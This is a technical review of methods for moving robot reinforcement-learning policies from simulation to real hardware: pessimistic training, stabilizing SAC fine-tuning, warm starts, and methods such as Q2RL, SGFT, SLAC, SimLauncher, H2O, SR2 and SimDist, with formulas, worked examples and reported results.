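Fitting the ranges to real data, as *DROPO* does, reduces the drawbacks of wide randomization, but it could weaken SPiDR's protection. Narrower ranges make the simulators' predictions more similar, which lowers the penalty. If the simulators all lack the same physical effect, the robot becomes less cautious without being any safer. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but the risk suggests that engineers should choose λ again after every recalibration.

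Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, express the price of caution as a formula. Their method never overestimates a policy's real reward. For every policy π, it computes a score *f*(π) that is no higher than the real value *V*(π), and then it chooses the policy π_f with the highest score. If π* is the best policy in reality, then

$$V(\pi^{\star})-V(\pi_f)\;\le\;V(\pi^{\star})-f(\pi_f)\;\le\;V(\pi^{\star})-f(\pi^{\star})$$

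The first step holds because *f* never exceeds *V*, and the second because π_f has the highest score. The robot therefore loses at most the amount by which the method underrates the best policy. If that policy is worth 80 points but the method scores it at 65, the robot will get at least 65.

To find such a score, Zhang and colleagues assume a known upper limit Γ on the distance between each simulator and reality. They evaluate a policy by its worst result in any system within that distance of the simulator. The real system is one of these, so the estimate can't exceed the policy's real score. With several simulators, they can either average the estimates or use the highest. Suppose three simulators give a policy guaranteed scores of 40, 55 and 70. The policy is then worth at least 70, while the average is 55. Adding a very inaccurate simulator with a guaranteed score of 3 would lower the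 average to 42 but leave the highest at 70. Using the highest estimate therefore means that a bad simulator does no harm, whereas in ordinary domain randomization it can make the policy worse. The actual algorithm takes the highest estimate at each step of the calculation, not just at the end.

An experiment tested the method on a simulated robot that collects cans. The robot can wait for someone to bring a can, or it can search, which earns a high reward if it finds a can but drains the battery and brings a large penalty if it doesn't. Searching succeeded 85 to 90% of the time in the seven training simulators, but only 10% of the time in the test system, which represented the real world. Methods without pessimism searched and did badly, while the pessimistic ones tended to wait.

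The pessimistic methods did well here because Γ was 0.8, just large enough to cover the difference between 90% and 10%. But if the real success rate had been 90%, the robot would have had the same simulators and the same Γ, so it would have waited just as often and missed most of the reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that domain randomization can outperform their method when the assumed distance is inaccurate. They suggest that even a small amount of data from the real system would allow a smaller Γ, which would make the policy less cautious.

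## Why can a simulator-trained policy get worse when it starts learning on the real robot?

Fine-tuning on the real robot can destroy much of what a policy learned in the simulator, even though it should improve the policy. As and colleagues studied this problem in training runs on three real robots: the cube-grasping Franka arm, the Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled race car that had to park at a given spot as quickly as possible.

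Even before fine-tuning, all three robots did worse in reality than in simulation. The car, for example, overshot its parking spot because its simulator models drifting poorly. Performance dropped by a similar amount for policies trained with PPO and those trained with SAC, the algorithm used for fine-tuning, so As and colleagues attribute the drop to the reality gap rather than the algorithm. Performance can drop further once the robot starts to learn.

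### How the actor and the critic depend on each other

SAC trains two networks together. The critic, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then keeps to its current policy. The actor is the policy itself. To train the critic, the program draws random batches of recorded steps from the replay buffer and moves each estimate toward a target:

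$$y=r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Here *r* is the reward the robot received, *s′* is the state it reached, and *a′* is an action the current actor would choose there. *Q̄* is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which steadies the target. The program then adjusts the actor to favor actions to which the critic assigns high values.

The critic can learn from steps recorded under older policies, so SAC needs far less data than PPO, which discards its data after each round of training. But only the reward *r* in the target comes from the robot. The rest is the critic's own estimate, so any error in that estimate carries over into the target used to train the critic.

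In an example with invented numbers, the real arm bumps the cube into a corner where the cube rarely ended up in simulation. The arm has a 10% chance of success from there, but the critic was trained on few such positions and rates the actor's next action at 0.9. The bump earned no reward, so with γ = 0.99 the critic's training target for the bump is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, when the correct value is about 0.10. The critic learns from this real failure that bumping the cube is nearly as good as grasping it, and the actor starts to bump the cube more often.

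### The downward spiral

The simulator-trained actor begins with actions that work well under simulated physics, but on the real robot, some of them lead to states where the critic's value estimates are badly wrong. The actor then shifts toward actions the critic overrates in those states, so the next episode produces more data from unfamiliar states and the errors grow. This process, which researchers call a "downward spiral", can leave the policy worse than it was before fine-tuning.

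As and colleagues use a bound from Kakade and Langford to show when learning is sure to help. The bound for a series of updates is the sum of the bounds for each one. If a single update turns the policy π into π⁺, then

$$J(\pi^{+})\ \ge\ J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{+}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\big(A(s_t,a_t)-2\,|\epsilon(s_t,a_t)|\big)\Big]$$

The advantage *A* is how much more reward an action brings than the previous policy would collect on average from the same state. The critic's error, ε, counts twice because the critic may overestimate the action the actor switches to and also underestimate the one it replaces.

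In a 250-step trial without discounting, if the new actions have an average advantage of 0.02 points and the critic's average error is 0.005, the update gains at least 250 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 2.5 points. If the average error is 0.03, the lower bound becomes 250 × (0.02 − 0.06) = −10 points, so the update may make the policy worse.

As and colleagues measured these errors by fine-tuning a simulated race car after a mild change in its physics. After every episode, they compared the critic's estimates with the rewards the car went on to collect. With ordinary SAC, the critic overrated a large share of the steps entering the replay buffer. In a run with their stabilizing changes, most errors stayed just above zero. They report rewards but not critic errors for the real robots, so the evidence that overestimation causes the instability is more direct in simulation.

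### Giving the critic time to catch up

Whenever the actor changes, the critic's estimates become slightly out of date because they describe the previous policy. To limit this, As and colleagues updated the actor only once for every 20 critic updates and lowered its learning rate so that each update changed it less. The earlier algorithm TD3 introduced such delays, but by default it updates the actor once for every two critic updates.

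A simplified model shows how the delay helps. Suppose that an actor update changes the correct action values by at most *L*η, where η is the actor's learning rate and *L* is how strongly the values respond to a change in the policy. Each critic update leaves a fraction ρ of the error it can correct, and the critic gets *M* updates before the actor moves again. Another part of the error, *b*, remains however long the critic trains, because the replay buffer lacks the data to correct it. The error that the critic still has when the actor next moves then settles at no more than

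$$b+\frac{\rho^{M}}{1-\rho^{M}}\,L\eta$$

If the correctable error is *x* just before an actor update, the update raises it to at most *x* + *L*η, and the critic's *M* updates then reduce that to ρ^*M*(*x* + *L*η). The error stops growing when this equals *x*, and solving for *x* gives the second term.

If each critic update leaves 90% of the error, 20 updates leave about 12%. With this invented value of ρ, the delays that As and colleagues compared would have the following effects:

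| Critic updates per actor update | Share of error left | Lasting error, as a multiple of *L*η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.14 |

Waiting for 20 updates instead of one makes the lasting error about 65 times smaller. Reducing the actor's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001, as in their simulated tests, would make it another 30 times smaller. Neither change reduces *b*. A real critic also doesn't have a fixed ρ, because correcting its estimate for one grasp can spoil its estimate for another. The model explains why a slower actor should help, but it can't be used to work out how slow the actor needs to be.

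In the simulated tests, As and colleagues trained policies under one set of physics and fine-tuned them under another. They replaced the arm's cube with a soft ball, reduced the ground friction for the Go1 and for a humanoid, and gave the car realistic tire forces. Longer delays and lower learning rates made fine-tuning much more stable on every robot. TD3 behaved similarly, and its performance sometimes dropped sharply when the delay was short.

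The next experiment compared two settings on each of the three real robots. In one, the actor was updated once every 20 critic updates, at the lower learning rate. In the other, it was updated with every critic update, at the critic's learning rate. The faster actor failed to improve on any of the robots, while the slower one learned efficiently. Because the settings differed in both update frequency and learning rate, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

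The slower actor still changed often, because the program ran 1,250 critic updates per episode, which allows about 62 actor updates. The robot keeps the same policy for a whole episode because computing an update usually takes longer than one control step.

### Keeping old data, then phasing it out

The critic is at first more accurate on the data it was trained on than on new data from the robot. As and colleagues therefore kept old data in a separate buffer and mixed it with the new data. Old data made up half of each training batch at first, and its share gradually fell to zero.

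Each robot went through four training runs per random seed. The first run learned only from its own real data, and each later run could also use the real data from the runs before it. Learning became faster and more reliable on all three robots as the data accumulated. This helps a laboratory that trains the same task repeatedly, but a robot on its first run has no earlier real data.

The learner does have the data from its simulator training, if someone saved it. In another experiment, As and colleagues loaded this data and phased it out over the first five episodes. Learning became considerably more stable and efficient, even though the data came from a simulator with inaccurate physics. The critic already had fairly small errors on the simulated steps, so including them kept its estimates from changing too abruptly. Phasing them out matters because a grip that works only in simulation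 would otherwise stay in the critic's training data as a success.

The exact mix of real and simulated data seems less important. On the arm and the car, starting with either 10% or 90% real data gave good results, as long as real data dominated later. Using more real data early improved performance but made training less stable.

### Collecting real data before changing the policy

If the old data is no longer available, the robot can run its prior policy for a while without training and store the results, which As and colleagues call a warm start. They collected 5,000 steps on the arm (20 episodes), 5,000 on the Go1 (5 episodes) and 1,250 on the car (5 episodes). Without a warm start, performance was significantly worse on the Go1 and the car. The arm learned well without one, so its 20 episodes were unnecessary.

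A warm start was not enough to stabilize training without a slower actor. When fast and slow actors began from the same warm start, training with the fast actor was still highly unstable.

The method comes from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024). It starts with a policy and a critic trained on a fixed set of recorded data, not in a simulator, and discards that data before fine-tuning. The paper calls a drop in performance "unlearning" if the policy may recover, and "forgetting" if fine-tuning destroys so much of the earlier training that recovery becomes nearly impossible. In a simulated kitchen, two standard algorithms worked as intended when they kept the old data, but without it their success rates fell to nearly 0% and never recovered.

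The critic can ruin a policy by underrating good actions as well as by overrating bad ones. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings often deliberately give low ratings to actions that don't appear in the data. Suppose the arm grips the cube well but at an unfamiliar angle. If the critic rates the next action at 0.1 when the correct value is 0.9, its training target for the good grip is also about 0.1, and the actor learns to avoid that grip.

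Zhou and colleagues also found that checking the critic only against the latest episodes would miss the damage. They fine-tuned with old data making up 25%, 10%, 5% or none of each batch. The critic's error on new data stayed small in every case, but its error on old data grew as the share of old data shrank.

Warm Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL) collects 5,000 steps with the unchanged policy and then switches to a version of SAC without pessimism. It also updates the actor once per four critic updates, a milder form of the delay that As and colleagues used. Filling the buffer with random actions hardly helped, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more data at the start. Warm-ups of 1,000 steps sometimes led to instability, and warm-ups of 20,000 steps slowed later learning on one task.

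On a real Franka arm, WSRL went from inserting a pegged block in 13 of 20 trials to inserting it in all 20. This took 18 minutes, with 11 for the warm-up and 7 for learning. SERL, which had the same recorded data but no pretrained networks, still failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes. However, Zhou and colleagues say that SERL takes over an hour on this task without human help, so they may have stopped it too early.

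In simulation, WSRL did no better on average when it kept the entire old dataset. This seems to conflict with the benefit that As and colleagues found, especially since their old data included simulated steps with the wrong physics. One likely reason is that As and colleagues phased out the old data within five episodes, while Zhou and colleagues loaded the whole dataset into the replay buffer, where it kept taking up part of the training batches. Old data may help the critic during its first few episodes and then slow its learning.

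### Choosing between the old action and the new one

Fine-tuning normally changes the prior policy directly, so a bad update can destroy a good behavior. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q2RL, a method that leaves the prior policy unchanged and trains a second one. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value.

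The old policies in their experiments copied human demonstrations and had no critic, so Q2RL has to construct one. It runs the old policy for a number of episodes, 100 for two of the three real tasks, and trains a network *V*(*s*) to predict the total reward that follows from each state. It then assumes that the old policy chooses better actions more often, following a standard model of human choice, and estimates

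$$\hat Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)+\mathcal H\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big]$$

The last term is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, and it makes the average value of the policy's actions equal *V*. If the old policy grips from above 80% of the time and from the side 20%, the formula gives the top grip a value 0.28 points above *V* and the side grip a value 1.11 points below it. But the old policy may choose a bad action often, and the formula will then give that mistake the highest value.

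Q2RL keeps one copy of this critic fixed to rate the old policy's actions. Another copy rates the new policy's actions and continues to learn:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{old}} & \text{if }\hat Q_{\text{old}}(s,a_{\text{old}})>Q_{\text{new}}(s,a_{\text{new}})\\ a_{\text{new}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule doesn't prevent overestimation. If the old action has a value of 0.6 and the learning critic estimates a new action at 0.7 when its true value is 0.3, the robot takes the worse action. Once real failures lower that estimate below 0.6, the robot returns to the old action. The error causes some failed attempts but doesn't erase the prior policy. Q2RL also penalizes the new policy for moving too far from the old one, which makes extreme actions less likely.

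Dodeja and colleagues compared Q2RL with IBRL on a real Franka arm. IBRL is an earlier method that also chooses between old and new actions, but it uses a single critic, which starts with random values.

| Task | Old policy | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Pipe assembly | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Sorting parts into a tray, with changed positions | 35% | 0% | 70% |

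Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials after at most two and a half hours of training. Dodeja and colleagues report results for the best version of the policy they evaluated, so the figures are probably somewhat high. A difference of one success on the peg task means little, but the large differences on the other two tasks are more convincing.

During training on the peg task, IBRL twice pushed against the board hard enough to make the robot shut down, while Q2RL caused no such faults. These shutdowns are among the few direct records of harmful behavior in these experiments, but two incidents on one task are too few to show how safe either method is.

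In a simulated kitchen task with only 19 demonstrations, Q2RL succeeded 85% of the time after 100,000 steps, compared with 31% for WSRL and 69% for the old policy. Much of WSRL's shortfall probably comes from its pretraining, which depends on an algorithm that learns poorly when every recorded attempt is a success. Zhou and colleagues had already found that WSRL works badly when pretraining fails. In a simulated door task, WSRL reached 100% after 300,000 steps and Q2RL 87%, but WSRL did so by exploiting the simulator with movements that wouldn't work on a real hand.

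Q2RL needs only the old policy's action probabilities and their entropy, which many simulator-trained policies could supply, but nobody has yet shown that it works as well with them as with policies that copy demonstrations. A policy that copies demonstrations usually begins with movements that succeeded on the real robot, while a simulator-trained policy may assign high probability to a grip that has never worked outside the simulator.

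### What the first real episodes cost

Fine-tuning can be fast. As and colleagues' robot arm needed only about ten minutes, and their car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials of about four seconds each, with people resetting the robots between episodes. But a team deciding whether to fine-tune a robot already in use would also want to know how many extra failures to expect before the policy improves.

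None of the three papers gives a total for this early loss on a real robot. As and colleagues plot the reward for each real episode, averaged over three random seeds. The plot shows when performance falls, but not how many cubes the arm dropped or whether anything broke. Three runs are also too few to detect rare collapses. If a setting fails in one run out of ten, three runs have a 73% chance of showing no failure.

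Zhou and colleagues examined the early period more closely, but only in simulation, where they tested the policy every 2,000 steps. WSRL's performance dipped after the warm-up and then recovered faster than that of the competing methods. For the real arm, they report success only before and after fine-tuning. The arm learned for seven minutes, or about 3,000 steps, so even testing every 2,000 steps would have measured the policy only once in between. Dodeja and colleagues likewise report final success rates for their real tasks. In one of their simulated tests, where they made the old policy's errors less like human ones, performance also dropped at first and then recovered.

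Zhou and colleagues argue that no method that discards its old data can avoid a dip in performance on every task, because in some tasks, such as inserting a peg with a millimeter of clearance, a tiny change in an action can turn success into failure. When they trained only the critic for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps, performance still dipped once the policy started to change.

A warm start also has a drawback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm's prior policy succeeds 60% of the time and the fine-tuned policy will succeed 90% of the time. If the arm starts learning immediately, its success rate drops to 20% for 15 episodes before reaching 90%. If it first runs the prior policy for 20 episodes, the drop disappears, but the arm still fails in about 40% of those episodes.

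| | Episodes before 90% success | Success rate during them | Lifts lost compared with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning immediately | 15 | 20% | 10.5 |
| Warm start first | 20 | 60% | 6 |

The warm start saves 4.5 lifts here, but it would use more lifts than it saved if the dip lasted eight episodes or fewer. On a robot that learns well without it, as the real arm did, the warm start would waste all six lifts. Keeping the simulator's data avoids this waste because the robot can start improving from its first episode.

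Failures can be harder to guard against during a dip than during a warm start, which the number of lost lifts doesn't show. The policy changes after every episode of a dip, so the next failure may be one that nobody has seen before, whereas in a warm start the operator sees the same policy fail repeatedly and can learn what to guard against.

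## What can a simulator supply besides a finished policy?

A finished policy turns observations straight into motor commands, so a reality gap affects it directly. Simulator training can also supply estimates of which situations are promising, sets of coordinated movements, recordings of successful attempts, models of what each action does, and exploration policies such as those of Wagenmaker and colleagues. The robot still has to learn part of the task in the real world, and these methods differ in which mistakes they prevent while it learns.

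### Judging progress with the simulator's values

A critic trained in simulation provides a value function, *V*_sim(*s*), the reward expected from state *s* onward. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites it, whereas Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning (SGFT) keeps it fixed and rewards the robot for reaching states with higher values. As Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* becomes

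$$\bar r(s,s')=r(s)+\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')-V_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

Suppose the simulator assigns a value of 0.4 when the gripper is above the cube, 0.7 when the fingers have closed around it and 0.1 when the cube has rolled away. With γ = 0.99, closing the fingers immediately earns 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.29 points, while knocking the cube away loses 0.30. Under the original scoring, neither action earns anything until the trial ends.

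Over an unlimited horizon, this change doesn't affect which policy is best, because the intermediate gains and losses cancel out. SGFT therefore also shortens the horizon. From each state, the robot maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s_t)+\gamma^H V_{\text{sim}}(s_H)\Big]$$

where *H* is now the number of steps it looks ahead, not the length of a trial. With *H* = 1, it chooses the action whose next state has the highest simulated value. A larger *H* relies more on real rewards. The simulator tells the robot where to go, and real practice teaches it how to get there.

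This removes one cause of the downward spiral, because the critic's own estimates are no longer part of its training target. But if the simulator's value for a state is too high, no amount of real data will correct it.

Yin and colleagues use a pendulum to explain why the values can still be useful when the physics is wrong. If the real joint has friction that the simulator leaves out, the motor can apply extra torque to cancel it. The pendulum then moves exactly as it did in simulation, so the same states are worth reaching, even though the commands are different. More generally, they require that in every state some real action satisfies

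$$r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]\ \ge\ V_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

The pendulum example assumes that the motor has unlimited torque. If the swing takes 1.5 newton-meters in simulation and friction adds 0.8, the real motor must produce 2.3. If it can produce only 2, the robot can't copy the simulated motion. The robot may then follow the value function toward states it can't reach.

When the condition holds and *H* is small enough, errors of up to ε in the value function lower the return by at most on the order of γ^*H* · ε. An earlier bound that doesn't assume the condition equals this quantity divided by 1 − γ^*H*, so it is 100 times larger when *H* = 1 and γ = 0.99.

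Ranking the states correctly isn't always enough, though. Suppose a cautious grip always leads to a state worth 0.6, while a bold grip succeeds half the time, reaching a state worth 1, and otherwise knocks the cube off the table, which is worth 0. The cautious grip is better, because the bold grip averages only 0.5. But if the simulator assigns 0.4 to the state the cautious grip leads to, the bold grip looks better, even though the three states are still in the right order.

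Yin and colleagues tested SGFT on a real Franka arm that had to hammer a nail, insert a table leg, and push a puck, a towel and a squishy ball. In simulation, they represented the towel and the ball as pucks. Policies transferred directly from simulation did poorly on all five tasks, even with domain randomization or calibration by *DROPO*. With SGFT, the arm reached 100% success on hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% on insertion within two hours.

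Ordinary fine-tuning with SAC learned more slowly than SGFT, and its performance sometimes dropped sharply for a period. SGFT also did better than a version that used the reshaped reward without the shorter horizon, so the reward alone doesn't explain the gain. SGFT discourages actions that lose progress but doesn't limit force, so an arm could damage the table while making good progress with the leg, unless the designers added a penalty for damage.

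### Giving the robot safer movements to choose from

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) addresses damage more directly, by changing which actions the robot can choose rather than judging its actions. The robot was a Tiago, which has two arms on a wheeled base. Controlling it directly means choosing 17 numbers ten times a second, and random choices rarely accomplish anything useful.

Training begins in a crude simulator with a network called a decoder, which turns one high-level command into five seconds of coordinated movement. Each part of the command controls one aspect of the scene, such as the position of the base, the direction of the camera or contact with a whiteboard. The simulator contains no task. Instead, the decoder receives a reward if a second network can identify the base command from the base's position, and a smaller penalty if other aspects of the scene also reveal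 that command. This encourages distinct movements that don't interfere with one another.

The decoder's reward also includes four safety penalties:

$$r_{\text{safe}}=-0.01\|a\|^2-0.1\|a-a_{\text{prev}}\|^2-0.2\,I_{\text{collision}}-0.05\,I_{\text{force}}$$

The first two penalize large actions and sudden changes from the previous action. The last two apply when the robot collides with something or experiences excessive force, and each *I* is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. If motor commands range from −1 to 1, switching one motor from full reverse to full forward incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 for the change alone, twice the penalty for a collision. These penalties are not strict limits like the one in a CMDP, because the decoder can still output a penalized movement if it earns enough reward.

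On the real robot, the decoder stays fixed and a new policy uses a version of SAC to learn which commands to give it. Each part of the task reward has its own critic, which uses only the parts of the command that affect it. Fifty minutes of practice contain 30,000 low-level steps but 600 high-level decisions. The first 60 decisions are random, but the decoder turns them into movements it was trained on under the safety penalties.

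Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with three alternatives: SERL, which learned from scratch on the robot; a policy taken straight from simulation; and RLPD, which combines earlier data with new experience and started with simulated task data. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials after training, with the number of safety violations during training on the real robot in parentheses.

| Task | SLAC | SERL | Direct transfer | RLPD |
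|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9 (1) | 0 (8) | 2 | 4 (34) |
| Wipe it from behind an obstacle | 8 (4) | 0 (22) | 2 | 2 (37) |
| Push trash into a tray | 9 (0) | 0 (6) | 4 | 3 (26) |
| Sweep trash into a bag | 7 (0) | 0 (9) | 0 | 0 (33) |

Across the four tasks, SLAC had 5 violations in 200 minutes of practice, or one every 40 minutes. RLPD had 130, or about one every minute and a half. That was almost three times as many as SERL, which used no simulator, so simulated experience doesn't automatically make a robot safer. One possible reason is that the simulated data taught RLPD to approach the board and the table but not to touch them gently.

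Four of SLAC's five violations occurred on the task with an obstacle, a trash can that wasn't in the simulator. The decoder had learned to avoid collisions in general but had never been trained near that obstacle, so the robot had to learn to avoid it in the real world. A fixed decoder also limits what the robot can learn, because more practice won't help with a task that needs finer movements than the decoder can produce.

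### Starting with simulated successes

SERL's failure on all four tasks shows how hard it is to learn when success is rare. People often help by demonstrating the task, but a policy trained in a simulator can also produce demonstrations. In *SimLauncher*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a detailed simulated copy of each task and used it to train a teacher and a camera-guided student, much as Xue and colleagues did for their humanoid.

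The student runs on the real robot until it has recorded 20 successes. In a task of placing a banana on a scale, it succeeded 73.3% of the time, so 20 successes should take about 27 attempts, including seven failures. A new policy then starts learning from batches made up of one quarter simulated successes, one quarter real successes and one half the robot's recent experience.

As in IBRL, the student also keeps proposing actions. The robot chooses between the student's action and the new policy's action, partly at random at first. In the banana task, if the critic rates one action 0.02 points higher, the robot initially picks it about 73% of the time. The student's proposals prevent many aimless early attempts, but the robot may still copy the student's mistakes.

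Wu and colleagues compared SimLauncher with IBRL and RLPD, which received 20 human demonstrations instead:

| Task | Training time | SimLauncher | IBRL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a banana on a scale | 37.5 min | 100% | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Put toast in a toaster | 41.8 min | 100% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Lift a can with a robot hand | 20.0 min | 100% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

The success rates come from 20 trials and three random seeds. Wu and colleagues took all the measurements when SimLauncher first reached 100% success, which favors SimLauncher somewhat. The other methods might have caught up later, but they would have made more mistakes in the meantime.

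A simulated demonstration is less useful than a human one, but it is easy to make more of them. Policies that imitated 20 human demonstrations of the banana task succeeded in 65% of real trials, compared with 45% for policies that imitated 20 simulated ones. The success rate rose to 70% with 100 simulated demonstrations and 75% with 1,000. The small gain from 100 to 1,000 suggests that larger quantities can't fully make up for the reality gap.

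Removing the real successes from training hurt SimLauncher more than removing the simulated successes or the action proposals. Without the real successes, the critic gave real experience lower values. The simulated data contained only successes and many real attempts failed, so the critic could learn to associate simulated images with success, a shortcut that is less useful when the training data also includes real successes.

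### Mixing data when some of the simulated physics is wrong

SimLauncher uses fixed proportions of simulated and real data, so a simulated grip that would never work on the real arm can count as much as an accurate one. A method from 2022 called H2O weights simulated steps by how realistic they are. It trains on a fixed set of real recordings and on new experience from an imperfect simulator. The weight of a simulated step is

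$$w=\frac{P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)}$$

If a grip holds the cube 90% of the time in simulation but only 45% of the time in reality, each simulated success has a weight of 0.5. Slips happen 10% of the time in simulation and 55% in reality, so each simulated slip has a weight of 5.5. The real probabilities are unknown, so the learner has to estimate these weights. No weight can correct for a slip that never happens in the simulator, because there is no simulated example to count more heavily.

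H2O also lowers the critic's values for simulated actions where the simulator and the real system differ a lot, and raises them for actions in the real data. The policy therefore tends to avoid behavior that works only because of a simulator error. However, H2O explores from the simulator's usual starting states, so errors can accumulate before it reaches an important part of the task.

Chen, Xie and colleagues, in *State Revisit and Re-explore* (2025), restart the simulator from states in the real recordings to avoid the errors that build up over a long simulation. If each simulated step has a 95% chance of staying close to what would really happen, a simulation has about an 8% chance of still being accurate after 50 steps. If it instead starts from a recorded state ten steps before the end, the chance is 60%.

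SR2 sorts the recorded states by reward and picks one at random. A second policy, the meta-policy, decides whether to restart the simulation there or at the usual starting point. The meta-policy's reward is the change in the main critic's value for the chosen state and action. This reward could be misleading, since the critic's value can rise either because the robot has found a better action or because the critic has become too optimistic.

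Chen and colleagues prove that exploring only from the usual starting state can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with task length. With suitable choices of restart states and meta-policy, SR2 needs only a polynomial number. This advantage depends on the recordings containing useful intermediate states. Jiang's result about collecting all the real data before using the simulator is relevant to H2O and SR2, which both work in that order.

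SR2 reportedly outperforms earlier methods. In the physical test, an 8-kilogram robot with wheels on its legs had to balance in place. SR2 didn't need to explore on the real robot during training, but people first had to collect a million real steps. At 50 steps a second, that would take about five and a half hours, and any falls during collection would also count as real-world mistakes.

### Correcting the predictions and keeping the goals

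H2O reduces the influence of wrong simulated physics, while *Simulation Distillation* (SimDist) corrects the physics with real data. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, a group of networks that predicts the outcome of a given series of robot actions. An encoder summarizes the robot's observations, a dynamics model predicts how that summary will change, and two other networks predict the reward and the long-term value.

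At each step, a planner tries out hundreds of possible action sequences in the world model. The score of a sequence with *T* steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\hat r_k+\gamma^T\hat v_T$$

where *r̂* is the predicted reward and *v̂* is the predicted value at the end. The planner combines the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and the robot carries out the first action of the result. For a four-legged Unitree Go2, the planner looks only half a second ahead. The value network accounts for everything after that.

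On the real robot, only the dynamics model continues to learn. After each recorded step, the encoder summarizes what the robot observed, and training reduces the difference between that summary and the dynamics model's prediction. A failed attempt is as useful for this as a successful one, because both show what the actions did. Like SGFT, this method keeps the critic's errors out of the training target.

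Levy and colleagues had the Go2 walk across slippery, sloping panels and across soft foam, with 15 trials at various speeds on each surface. IQL is another algorithm that starts from earlier data and then keeps learning. Both IQL and RLPD started from a policy that imitated the simulated expert.

| Method | Slippery slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| SimDist before real training | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
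| Imitation policy before real training | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| IQL after real training | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| RLPD after real training | 0 of 15 | not tested |
| SimDist after real training | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Real-world training used 36 minutes of data on the slope and 32 on the foam. RLPD made the robot too unstable on the foam to evaluate. On the slope, SimDist started out worse than the imitation policy, possibly because it planned with wrong predictions about friction. After the update, the model correctly predicted that a front foot would slip, and the planner chose different movements.

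SimDist also learned to insert a peg and attach a table leg with a UR5e arm. Across the arm and walking tasks, it typically scored about twice as high as the best alternative. Its predicted value rose during a successful peg insertion and fell sharply when the arm dropped the peg in a failed attempt, so the value function learned in simulation still tracked progress on the real robot.

The quality of the world model depends heavily on simulated mistakes. Levy and colleagues mixed the expert's actions with those of less-trained policies and added bursts of random movement. In simulated tests, SimDist succeeded at peg insertion 90% of the time after training on this mixture, but only 10% of the time after training on the same amount of data from the expert alone. A planner has to recognize bad action sequences to reject them, and the expert's data contain few examples of them.

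The planner can avoid only the mistakes it can predict. Until the dynamics model accounts for the slippery floor, the planner may choose a step that makes the robot fall. If the reward model doesn't assign a low reward to a harmful outcome, better predictions of the movement won't prevent it.

### What people still have to provide

None of these methods removes all the human work. In the SimLauncher experiments, people put the objects back by hand after each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. They also marked the objects in the first camera image so that software could track them. SimLauncher replaced human demonstrations but needed a detailed simulated copy of each task.

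SLAC needs much less simulation work. Each scene took under 20 minutes to build, and the simulator didn't need marker stains or a task reward. But people still have to define the real task's reward and choose which aspects of the scene the commands should control. Hu and colleagues leave automatic resets and rewards for future work.

SGFT learned from object positions, which the researchers obtained from visual markers or color detection. Yin and colleagues found that tuning all the methods for the real robot took a lot of time. SimDist can estimate rewards from camera images, so nobody has to label each real step. It can also learn without human demonstrations, although 20 demonstrations improved its results on the arm. Someone still has to write the simulated rewards, and the trials have to start from suitable positions.

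### Which transferred part survives a reality gap best?

The success rates can't settle this question, because the robots, tasks and sensors were different.

| Method | Transferred from simulation | Real practice | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGFT | Value function and initial policy | Up to 1 hour; 2 hours for insertion | 100%; 70% for insertion |
| SLAC | Movement decoder | 50 minutes | 70–90% |
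| SimLauncher | Demonstrations and proposed actions | 20–42 minutes | 100% |
| SimDist, walking tasks | World model | 32–36 minutes | 93–100% |

RLPD's success rate depended heavily on the setting. It succeeded 20 to 65% of the time in the SimLauncher tests, 0 to 40% in the SLAC tests and never on SimDist's slippery slope. A difference between the results of two of the new methods could easily come from the tasks too.

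The best evidence comes from experiments that change one part of a method at a time. SimDist went from 0 to 14 successes on the slope when only its dynamics model changed, so the encoder, reward model and value function from simulation were already good enough for the task, but the original dynamics model wasn't. In another test, updating the encoder as well made the robot fail completely, because the reward and value networks no longer received the kind of input they were trained on. Updating the value function erased much of what it had learned. These tests show that a small amount of real data can damage the simulated values, but not that those values were accurate.

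Levy and colleagues also compared SimDist with SGFT on the two arm tasks. SGFT avoided a collapse but learned more slowly than SimDist. Both used values from simulation, but SimDist could also use its world model to evaluate actions that the robot hadn't tried. This comparison is more useful than the table, although SGFT used camera images here and object positions in its original experiments.

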